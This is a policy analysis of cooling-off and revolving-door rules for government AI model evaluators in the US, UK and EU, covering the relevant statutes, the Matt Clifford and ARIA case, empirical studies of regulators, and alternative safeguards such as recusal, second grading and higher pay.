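An evaluator at the American centre could resign on a Friday and start work at a frontier lab the following Monday, because American law mostly limits whom she may contact on the lab's behalf, not whether she may work there. In Britain and at the European Commission, an evaluator may need permission before taking such a job.

### American limits on contacting the government

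The main limits are in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, or 18 U.S.C. 207. It makes it a crime for a former federal employee to contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence it on certain matters. The ban lasts for life if she worked on the matter "personally and substantially", and two years if she was only responsible for it in her last year, for example because her staff did the work. Senior staff also face a one-year ban on contacting their former agency to seek action on any matter.

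The lifetime and two-year bans apply only to a "particular matter" that involved a specific party, such as a contract with one company, and not to general policy. An evaluator who had not been senior could leave for OpenAI and tell NIST the next day that its testing guidance is too demanding for labs.

Section 207 also leaves her free to advise the lab in private. She could draft the lab's objections to a test she had run herself, as long as they weren't presented to the government as hers. Congress was stricter with trade and treaty negotiators, who for a year after leaving may not use confidential information to advise anyone, even in private, about talks that are still going on.

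There is also an exception for purely scientific or technological information, if the former employee follows procedures that the agency accepts. Explaining to old colleagues how a model's safeguards work would probably qualify, but arguing that a flaw in those safeguards is minor probably wouldn't.

### Is a voluntary model test a "particular matter"?

A test of one company's model under a signed agreement is probably a particular matter under the statute. The statute's examples include investigations, applications, contracts and court proceedings, and the list is open-ended. A model test isn't a clear match for any of them, because the lab isn't applying for anything and the centre neither approves the model nor accuses the company of wrongdoing. But the centre tests models under agreements with named companies, and those agreements resemble contracts. This conclusion is an inference from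 the statute's wording, and no court appears to have decided the question. The argument would be weaker if the agreement didn't bind either side.

The scope of the ban is less clear. Suppose an evaluator tests a lab's model in 2026 and then joins the lab, which submits its next model in 2027. If the whole agreement counts as one matter, she can't argue the lab's case to the centre on the new model either. If each test is a separate matter, the lifetime ban covers only the 2026 model, which the lab may soon replace.

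The regulation on the lifetime ban, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, uses the same specific-party test. Ethics officials decide whether two matters are the same by comparing their facts, parties and confidential information, and by considering how much time has passed. They could reasonably decide either way about two models from one lab, which share a party and perhaps some confidential information but can differ greatly in ability, as AISI found when it tested two versions of Mythos a month apart.

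### Are evaluators senior staff?

For most employees, seniority depends on pay. The one-year ban applies to anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal appointees. Level II paid $225,700 in 2025, so the threshold was about $195,000. Supplements for expensive areas don't count towards basic pay, and without them the ordinary federal pay scale went up to only about $162,700. An evaluator on that scale would not be senior, but the centre's director or a specialist on an exceptional salary might be. Company employees on loan to an agency under a federal exchange programme count as senior whatever their pay.

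The Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for some posts if the ban would make them too hard to fill. It can also treat part of a department as a separate agency, so a former director of the centre might be barred from lobbying the whole Commerce Department or only NIST. In either case she could lobby the White House about anything except tests covered by the longer bans, even though the Associated Press's sources said the centre had been asked to report there informally.

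The law is stricter about work for foreign governments. For a year after leaving, a senior official may not advise one in order to influence an American decision, even in private. A former director could help Anthropic prepare its arguments to the Commerce Department, but she couldn't do the same for AISI, which is part of the British government.

### Looking for a job while still in office

A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies before an official leaves. She commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a particular matter that affects the finances of a company with which she is negotiating a job. Federal ethics rules require her to recuse herself even earlier, once she has sent the company her CV or answered its approach with anything other than a refusal. The statute also covers her investments, so an evaluator who kept shares in her former lab would normally have to stay out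 of tests of its models.

A test counts as affecting a lab's finances only if the effect is direct and predictable, which isn't always obvious. A public report that a model's safeguards had failed might drive away the lab's customers, while a privately reported flaw that the lab quickly fixed might cost it almost nothing. A cautious ethics officer would probably ask the evaluator to step aside in both cases.

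These rules don't cover someone who hopes for a job but hasn't yet discussed one. An evaluator who only stayed on good terms with several labs, as patent examiners seem to have done with law firms, would have nothing to report and no duty to step aside.

### The stricter rule for bank examiners

Congress went further with senior bank examiners in 2004. Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), some of them can't take any pay from a bank they examined, or from a company that controls it, for a year after leaving, whether as an employee, director or consultant. The ban covers anyone who had continuing, broad responsibility for examining the bank for at least two of their last 12 months in office. The banking agencies implemented it through joint rules, published in the Federal Register as *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

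An examiner who breaks the rule faces an order barring them from the banking industry for up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The head of the agency can waive the restriction after certifying in writing that the waiver wouldn't affect the integrity of the agency's supervision.

The ban still allows a senior examiner to immediately join a competitor of the bank they examined, and a junior examiner to join the bank itself. No equivalent law covers AI evaluators. If Congress applied the same ban to them, someone who had led the testing of Anthropic's models would have to wait a year to join Anthropic but could join OpenAI immediately.

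### British rules, by grade

AISI's staff are civil servants, so they come under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. The requirements depend on grade, not pay, and a well-paid evaluator may still rank below the Senior Civil Service (SCS), which starts at deputy director.

| Grade | How long the rules last | When the person must apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the SCS | One year, or exceptionally up to two | If the new job meets one of seven conditions | The department |
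| SCS1 and SCS2 (deputy directors and directors) | Two years | If the new job meets one of seven conditions | The department |
| SCS3 (directors general) and permanent secretaries | Two years | For every new job | Usually the prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |

Under the British rules, most evaluators who joined a lab would have to apply for approval. The conditions that trigger an application include any official dealings with the new employer in the past two years and access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Staff who tested them would find it hard to deny having had official dealings with Anthropic, and they might also have information useful to OpenAI. The British conditions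 are broad enough to avoid the American argument about what counts as a particular matter.

An official who has to apply may not accept or announce the job until the application succeeds. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid her to lobby the government for her new employer. It can also restrict the work, for example by keeping her out of the company's dealings with her old department. During a waiting period the department should try to find her other work. If it can't, it may consider paying her, after consulting the Cabinet Office.

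The Cabinet Office's guidance, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, explains what counts as lobbying. A former official may answer the government's questions and supply factual information, but may not ask for meetings or a decision. A former AISI evaluator who now works at a lab could therefore tell AISI how a safeguard works if AISI asked, but couldn't ask it to soften a report.

The guidance also counts a return to a former profession in the applicant's favour, because she had experience of the sector before joining government. This could help many AISI staff. Clark (2025), then a junior technology minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had recruited from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The guidance's reasoning is sensible if the concern is that the job is a reward for favours, because a lab might have hired the same person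 anyway. It is less convincing if the concern is loyalty, which is likely to be strongest among the lab's former employees.

### Who applies the British rules

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials. Ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and Crown servants apply to the Civil Service Commission, according to the government's notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025). Stuart, who leads the Commission, notes in *Advising on exits* (2025) that it already regulated entry to the civil service.

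This changed little for an ordinary evaluator, because her department still decides, but the Commission now has some oversight of those decisions. Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* reports that Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, asked the Commission to regularly audit departments' decisions on officials below director general, to make them more consistent.

Breaking the rules carries no fine or criminal penalty. The Commission can publish breaches on its website and in its annual report, and departments must tell the new employer about any conditions, so enforcement depends heavily on reputation. Departments publish summaries of their decisions on officials at SCS1 and SCS2 but not on more junior staff. An evaluator below those grades could therefore join a lab with no public record of the department's decision or any conditions it set.

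### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, unlike AISI and the American centre, has legal power over general-purpose AI models. Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations applies to its officials. It also applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025).

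For two years after leaving, former EU staff must tell their institution before taking up new work. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), the institution can restrict or forbid a job that relates to the person's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. An AI Office evaluator who wanted to join a lab she had tested would clearly meet the first condition. The second would depend on the job and on what she knew.

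In principle, senior officials also face a 12-month ban on lobbying their old institution about matters they were responsible for in their last three years there. The European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022) defines "senior" as directors, principal advisers, heads of cabinet and those above them. The ban would cover the AI Office's director but not an ordinary evaluator.

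The Commission's decisions for 2021 covered 30 activities declared by 18 former senior managers. Half of the activities started more than 12 months after the managers had left. Of the other 15, the Commission thought that six might involve lobbying. It forbade one of those six and allowed the other five with conditions.

One of the five was Carles Esteva Mosso's move from a senior post in the competition department to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission barred him from working on cases he had been responsible for. For two years, he also couldn't contact the department's staff on the firm's behalf and had to turn away major companies that had taken an active part in certain high-profile cases he had handled. These conditions are much closer to a limit on employment than anything in section 207.

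Strict rules can have little effect in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that officials seemed to have treated the rules as a formality. Its examples included people from DG CNECT, the department that now contains the AI Office.

### One evaluator's departure

A hypothetical evaluator spends her last year in government trying to get past the safeguards of one lab's model. She also supervises a colleague who tests a second lab's model, but does not work on that test herself. She then accepts a job at the first lab. The table compares what would happen if she left the American centre on ordinary pay and if she left AISI from a post below the SCS. It assumes that American law treats each model test as a particular matter.

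| | Leaving the American centre | Leaving AISI |
|---|---|---|
| While looking for the job | Must stop work that affects the lab's finances | Must apply before accepting |
| First day after leaving | Can start work, but can't lobby the government about either test | Can start only if her department has approved the job without a waiting period |
| After one year | No change | The rules normally end, but confidentiality continues |
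| After two years | Can lobby about the test she only supervised | The rules have ended even if her post carried the longer period |
| Permanently | Can't lobby about the test she worked on | Must keep confidential information secret |

In the American case, she could start helping the lab train its next model to pass the kind of test she used to run on her first day there, and she could write the lab's private response to her own findings. She couldn't call her old colleagues to argue for a milder report on the model she had tested. If she had been paid enough to count as senior staff, she also couldn't ask her former agency to act on any other matter for the first year.

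In the British case, the department decides when she can start. If it made her wait three months and barred her for the rest of the year from lobbying and from handling the lab's relations with AISI, she could start designing safeguards in the fourth month. After the year, she could normally phone AISI to dispute its findings, as long as she didn't use confidential information. She could even dispute the findings on the model she had tested, which the American evaluator could not do even decades later.

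### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 shows how the British government handles a conflict of interest with a frontier lab, although he wasn't an evaluator. He had given evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 as the prime minister's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit. He also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and became the prime minister's adviser on AI in January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records in a later update that he had sold his shares in Faculty Science.

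Clifford was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clifford's job at Anthropic covers its relations with governments outside North America, and that he had planned to remain ARIA's chair. Officials therefore had to decide whether he could hold both posts, which they assessed under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, not the rules for departing civil servants.

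Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026) to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. In August they agreed that he would recuse himself from decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic, and that Anthropic would gain no advantage from information he obtained at ARIA. The department's interim permanent secretary approved these terms.

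The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, Onwurah asked the government what assessment it had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), he said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan notes that, according to The Guardian, pressure from senior MPs forced him out.

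On the day of the announcement, the House of Commons committee on business and trade also wrote to the business secretary. Its letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), raised concerns about the reported decision to let Clifford stay on while he held what the committee called a "global lobbying role".

McDonald let Clifford remain as chair until 6 November, on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. Clifford had to stay out of decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might benefit Anthropic disproportionately, and he could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these safeguards.

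Officials had known about the conflict for over a month and decided that recusal was enough. Clifford resigned only after MPs and the public found out. This doesn't prove that the August decision was wrong, and McDonald's letter contains no suggestion that Clifford favoured Anthropic. McDonald expressed confidence in the new terms but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's processes. He didn't identify any conflict that would be too serious for recusal.

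McDonald also didn't answer Onwurah's questions about AI safety, leaving them to the Minister for Artificial Intelligence. They had become more pressing because Anthropic had just declined to submit its latest model to AISI, as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported. McDonald's letter doesn't connect Clifford to that decision, and Clifford's post at ARIA gave him no role in testing models.

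Recusal would be harder for an evaluator than for Clifford. ARIA funds many fields, from neurotechnology to climate science, so Clifford, as its chair, could step aside from decisions about AI companies and still have plenty to do. An evaluator who had to avoid Anthropic's models would be unable to do a large part of her job.

The former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI while in office, advises Anthropic under simpler conditions. Bicer (2026) reports that ACOBA thought his appointment could offer "unfair access and influence". He may not lobby the government on Anthropic's behalf, and he said his work would be internal and his earnings would go to charity. Unlike Clifford, he had already left the government post that created the concern, so he had no official decisions to recuse himself from.

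## Whether cooling-off rules work, and the alternatives

A cooling-off period bars a former official from taking certain jobs, or from contacting her old office for an employer, for a fixed time after she leaves. It can affect how much the future job is worth to her, how useful her contacts still are when she starts it, who applies to the agency, and when people leave. Supporters of longer periods mostly focus on the job's value and the contacts, while opponents worry about who will apply.

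### What a wait takes away

Suppose a lab would pay an evaluator £200,000 a year more than her institute does, and she plans to retire in five years. Moving now would earn her an extra £1 million. If she first had to wait a year on her institute salary, moving would earn her an extra £800,000, which is a fifth less but still a large incentive. If a gentle report would raise her chance of getting the job by 5 percentage points, writing one is worth £50,000 to her without the wait and £40,000 with it.

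The wait matters less over a longer career, since one year is only 4% of 25 years. An unpaid wait would cost her more than a paid one. If she earned AISI's usual maximum of £145,000, an unpaid year would cut the £1 million to £655,000. Any wait would also cost her more if the lab's share price rose quickly.

A general wait also weakens the incentive to test thoroughly, because it reduces what an evaluator can gain by a fifth, whether she hopes to be hired for rigour or for leniency.

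*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. Silvia Vannutelli, an economist who studies revolving-door laws, told Northwestern IPR that connections usually lose value over time, which is the main argument for making politicians wait before they lobby. That argument matters less for an evaluator, because a lab would probably hire her to find and fix flaws in its models. A year away would make her knowledge of the institute's unpublished tests less useful to the lab, but her technical skills might become dated too.

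### Staff who turn down pay to avoid a ban

The American one-year contact ban depends mostly on basic pay, so someone who wants to lobby after leaving has a reason to earn slightly less than the threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for such people in about 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they estimated how many people would have earned each salary without the threshold, allowing for the clustering of salaries at the top of each pay grade.

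In 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC, more people than expected had salaries just below the threshold. Employees there would give up as much as an estimated $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of average pay, to stay below it. Employees close to the threshold received fewer promotions and smaller pay rises, though they were no less likely to get bonuses. People who had been just below it were more likely than others to leave government and become lobbyists, although very few in either group did so.

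The SEC provides a useful check because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2014, and salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found similar behaviour in Congress after a 2007 law imposed a one-year contact ban on staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in the 33 agencies respond to the prospect of an outside job. The estimate comes from people who would otherwise have earned a little more than the threshold, so it doesn't mean that half of all staff turned down a pay rise. Only 4.3% of staff in those agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimate is still good evidence that some officials think about their next job years before they have an offer.

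An institute could avoid this problem by basing its rule on the work a person did, as Congress did for senior bank examiners. An evaluator might still turn down an assignment so that she could later work for a particular lab, but her managers would be more likely to notice.

### Did officials become stricter?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the end of the SEC's exemption to test whether a restriction changes how officials do their jobs. They compared enforcement attorneys who earned slightly more than the threshold, and so came under the ban from 2014, with attorneys who earned slightly less. The sample covers 609 attorneys between 2010 and 2017, all earning within $5,000 of the threshold.

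The two groups had similar enforcement records before 2014. Afterwards, the attorneys above the threshold brought more enforcement actions than those below it. They were also more likely to lead cases and to file cases that the defendant contested. If the hope of a job had been making attorneys tougher, the ban should have made them more lenient.

However, few attorneys stayed above the threshold once crossing it triggered the ban. Their share of the sample fell from 36% to 6%, leaving only about 60 yearly records after the change. Many of the attorneys who stayed above it may have already decided to spend their careers at the SEC. The result could therefore be a selection effect, in which the ban separated attorneys who wanted to leave from those who didn't but made no one tougher.

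The evidence from insurance is stronger. Each US state has a commissioner who decides when to examine an insurer's finances and whether it must correct its accounts. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traced the careers of 271 commissioners in office between 2000 and 2018. More than a third later worked in the insurance industry. While in office, these commissioners carried out 9% fewer examinations a year than the others, and their examinations were 7% less likely to lead to a correction.

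Twelve states changed their revolving-door laws during this period, and all but one made them stricter. Most of the changes limited former commissioners' ability to lobby their old department or help companies they had regulated. The laws covered state officials in general, so lawmakers probably weren't reacting to how insurance commissioners behaved. Tenekedjieva used a difference-in-differences design to test whether commissioners who later joined the industry changed their behavior more than those who didn't.

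After the laws became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry increased their rate of examinations relative to other commissioners. The increase began about a year after the law changed, with no sign of it beforehand. For large insurers, which were the most likely future employers, examinations by these commissioners were 4.1% less likely to lead to a correction than other commissioners' examinations before the law changed, and 1.5% more likely afterwards. The result for routine examinations of all insurers was not statistically significant.

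Tenekedjieva concludes that the laws changed commissioners' incentives and that selection can't be the whole explanation. But she groups commissioners by the jobs they took later, and the laws may have affected which jobs they took. If stricter laws kept the most lenient commissioners out of the industry, those who still joined it would look tougher on average even if no commissioners had changed their behavior.

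It is also unclear whether the same rules would affect an evaluator. Many former commissioners work in government relations, so a ban on contacting their old department makes them much less useful to an employer. But a lab could still get most of what it wants from a former evaluator who never spoke to government again.

The results for electricity are weaker. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied electricity prices between 1960 and 1996, as states adopted these laws at different times. State commissioners regulate what electricity companies can charge, so prices should fall if a law makes commissioners less generous. Law and Long found no effect on prices for residential or commercial customers. Industrial prices were 5 to 9% lower in each of the first four years after a state adopted a law, but the effect then faded.

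Even this overstates the change. By the same estimates, industrial prices were already about 4% below their expected level in the year before the law, so they fell only about 1 to 5 percentage points further afterwards. Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because companies eventually had to pass on rising costs, or because they found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign donations. They also suggest that industrial customers gained because they could still hire former commissioners, in which case the laws partly replaced one possible employer with another.

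### Who applies, and when people leave

*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) reports that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise. Law and Long also collected information on 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Their average tenure was 6.6 years, but those barred from working on their old cases after leaving had served about three years less than the others. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job.

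We would expect this if the laws discouraged ambitious people from becoming commissioners, but states with and without the laws may have differed in other ways. Law and Long warn against reading too much into such a small sample. They argue that terms were shorter because a commissioner who stays longer handles more cases that she is barred from working on after she leaves. An evaluator under a similar rule might want to leave before she had tested every major lab's models.

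Politicians seem to respond differently. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states adopted revolving-door laws. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, sitting legislators also became less likely to leave, and the fall in new candidates was steepest among independents and moderates.

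A rule that reduces the number of candidates does not necessarily lower their quality. *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) finds that restricting jobs that depend on political connections mainly deters less skilled people, presumably because more skilled people have other options. The finding is less reassuring for evaluators, because a rule that kept them out of labs would restrict the jobs that reward their skills.

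A new rule can also prompt people to leave before it starts. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2023), a consumer advocacy group, Florida's insurance commissioner resigned effective 28 December 2022 and then became a lobbyist for the industry. A stricter lobbying ban took effect four days after he left. An institute that announced a longer cooling-off period for all its staff could lose several evaluators in the same way, unless it applied the rule only to new recruits.

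Tenekedjieva couldn't test the effect on recruitment. Commissioners are typically in their mid-40s and often have years of government experience, so they are unlikely to change careers because of a new law. She thinks younger people might avoid government altogether, but her data cover too short a period to show it.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate the effects on recruitment using a mathematical model rather than job applications. In the model, extending the federal ban from one year to two reduces leniency by 0.5% and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban raises leniency by 1.7% and the number of willing people by about 0.2%.

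The model assumes that a 1% fall in the lifetime value of a government career reduces the supply of staff by 0.25%. If specialists were four times as responsive, a two-year ban would reduce supply by about 0.5%. This effect is still small, partly because federal staff can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down. Evaluators couldn't avoid a compulsory wait that way. The estimates have also changed a lot between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of an earlier version, lists 13 agencies with unusual clustering instead of 33, and estimates that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2%.

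No study appears to measure how cooling-off rules affect applications from technical staff, let alone AI evaluators. Evidence from legislators and utility commissioners is a poor guide because machine learning researchers often choose between an institute and a lab at the start, and even a modest restriction could change their decision. An institute could measure the effect by advertising similar posts with different waiting periods and comparing the number of qualified applicants.

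### How strict should an institute's rules be?

Strict cooling-off rules are attractive for AI institutes because the rewards of joining a lab are so large and outsiders see so little of the institutes' work. Limiting former evaluators' contact with the government would do little about this, since a lab can benefit from their skills without that contact. Only a waiting period before an evaluator can join a lab would make the job less valuable to her. It would also protect honest evaluators from the suspicion that they wrote their last report to win a job.

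The main objection to cooling-off rules is that they could deter recruits, since an institute competes with labs for the same few specialists. If an evaluator planned to spend two years at an institute, a one-year wait would keep her out of the labs for three, and she could avoid this by joining a lab straight away. Kempf told Chicago Booth that a cooling-off period for financial regulators could be "detrimental" because it might hurt their job opportunities. Wollmann generally favours slowing the revolving door but warned that a government that recruits legal experts only from its own ranks won't have many to choose from.

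A cooling-off period could also remove a reason to do good work, if Kempf is right about rating analysts and Duchin and colleagues are right about agency heads. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose study found favouritism, suggest that agencies may need to tolerate some corruption to get competent staff.

A one-year wait leaves most of the incentive in place, as the £800,000 example shows, and a wait long enough to remove it would probably deter many of the people an institute needs. A better compromise would be to apply the wait only to labs whose models the evaluator had recently taken a leading part in testing.

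Such a rule makes it less valuable for an official to please the lab she is testing, but doesn't reduce what she could gain by impressing the others. In the earlier example with six employers, a strict finding lowered an official's chance of a job at the firm concerned by 5 percentage points and raised her chances at the rest by a total of 5 points. If a wait made a job at the firm concerned worth a fifth less, her loss would be equivalent to only 4 points, so she would gain overall by being strict. A wait that covered all six employers would reduce the loss and the gain equally, leaving them balanced. The narrow rule would still become a general ban for anyone who led tests of every lab's models, so managers would have to limit how many labs each person worked on.

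### Remedies for particular decisions

Cooling-off rules apply after an evaluator has made her decisions. Several other remedies could affect the decisions more directly.

| Remedy | Effect it targets | Decision it could improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of job talks | Conflicts that managers don't know about | How to word a report | Less privacy for staff, and no protection against unspoken hopes |
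| Recusal | Favours to a likely employer | When to stop searching for dangerous abilities | Fewer specialists available for that lab's models |
| Waiting period for arrivals from labs | Loyalty and blind spots | Which tests to run | Less use of people who know the lab's systems |
| Second grading | Leniency from any cause | How serious a flaw is | Experts' time |
| Fixed publication rules | Pressure from labs, managers or ministers | Whether and when to publish | Labs may stop sharing models |
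| Higher pay | The gap between institute and lab salaries | How hard to search | A larger salary bill |
| Paid leave before a new job | Fresh contacts and inside information | How to word the last reports before leaving | Salaries for people who aren't working |

Disclosure and recusal are easy to manage if only a few people are looking for jobs at once, but they don't cover anyone who only hopes for an offer. Tabakovic and Wollmann think monitoring contacts between patent examiners and lawyers has the same weakness. They also considered hiding officials' names from the firms those officials oversee, but think most firms would soon work out who they were dealing with. Labs that regularly speak to AISI's testers could easily identify them.

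When there are few labs, recusal can take away a large share of an evaluator's work. If she divides her time equally between four labs, recusing herself from one means the institute loses a quarter of her normal work. If she is discussing jobs with two of them, it loses half.

There is better evidence for a waiting period for people arriving from industry. In the study of SEC accountants, bias was strongest for three to five years. A 2015 bill in Congress would have made financial regulators step aside for two years from actions that substantially benefited a former employer, according to Chicago Booth, but two years might be too short. The American Accounting Association restricts people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years, according to McCombs School of Business.

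A five-year cooling-off period would be very hard for an institute that recruits from a handful of labs. The institute could instead let a new hire explain how her old lab's models work, but have her colleagues choose the tests. This would keep most of the benefit of her knowledge, although her colleagues might still adopt her blind spots.

Second grading would discourage bias as well as help researchers detect it years later, because an evaluator who knew that another expert might grade the same flaw would have less reason to call it minor. If each second grade took half a day, checking 600 flaws would take 300 working days, more than one person works in a year. Checking a random third would take 100 days, and evaluators still wouldn't know which of their grades would be checked.

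Kalmenovitz and colleagues also favour stronger oversight within agencies. In their model, doubling the cost of leniency to an official cuts leniency by 50.2%, compared with 0.5% for doubling the ban. However, this result comes largely from their assumption that the benefit of leniency rises roughly in line with its amount, while the cost rises with the square of the amount. Doubling the cost then roughly halves the amount of leniency that suits the official best, regardless of the payroll data. The model also predicts a 4.1% fall in the supply of staff, because officials can no longer raise their future pay by being lenient, though an agency might not want to keep everyone who left for that reason.

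Fixed publication rules are the only remedy in the table that deals directly with political pressure and dependence on access, as well as job prospects. For example, an institute could commit to publishing its main results within 60 days of a model's release, unless a named official recorded a security reason for delay. If the report also named the evaluators as authors, other labs could see who had done rigorous work, which would give evaluators a career reason to be strict. But a lab that disliked the rule could stop sharing its models, and named evaluators might come under more pressure.

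Higher pay reduces the temptation in all of an evaluator's decisions, including how hard to search, which is especially difficult for others to check. In the opening example, raising the evaluator's pay by £40,000 a year would reduce the £1 million gain to £800,000, as a one-year wait would. For 100 technical staff, this would cost £4 million a year before tax and pensions, or about 6% of AISI's £66 million annual funding. Unlike a wait, it would also help with recruitment. But if a lab offered £1 million a year more, the same rise would close only 4% of the gap.

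Paid leave would be cheaper. If five people a year left for labs and each spent a year on leave at £145,000, it would cost £725,000. The leave could begin as soon as an evaluator accepted an offer, so she wouldn't write any more reports on her next employer. Being paid would make the wait easier for applicants to accept, but the institute would lose a year of work from people it had struggled to recruit. A lab that wanted someone badly enough could also offer a signing bonus that made the job worth as much to her as it would have been without the wait.
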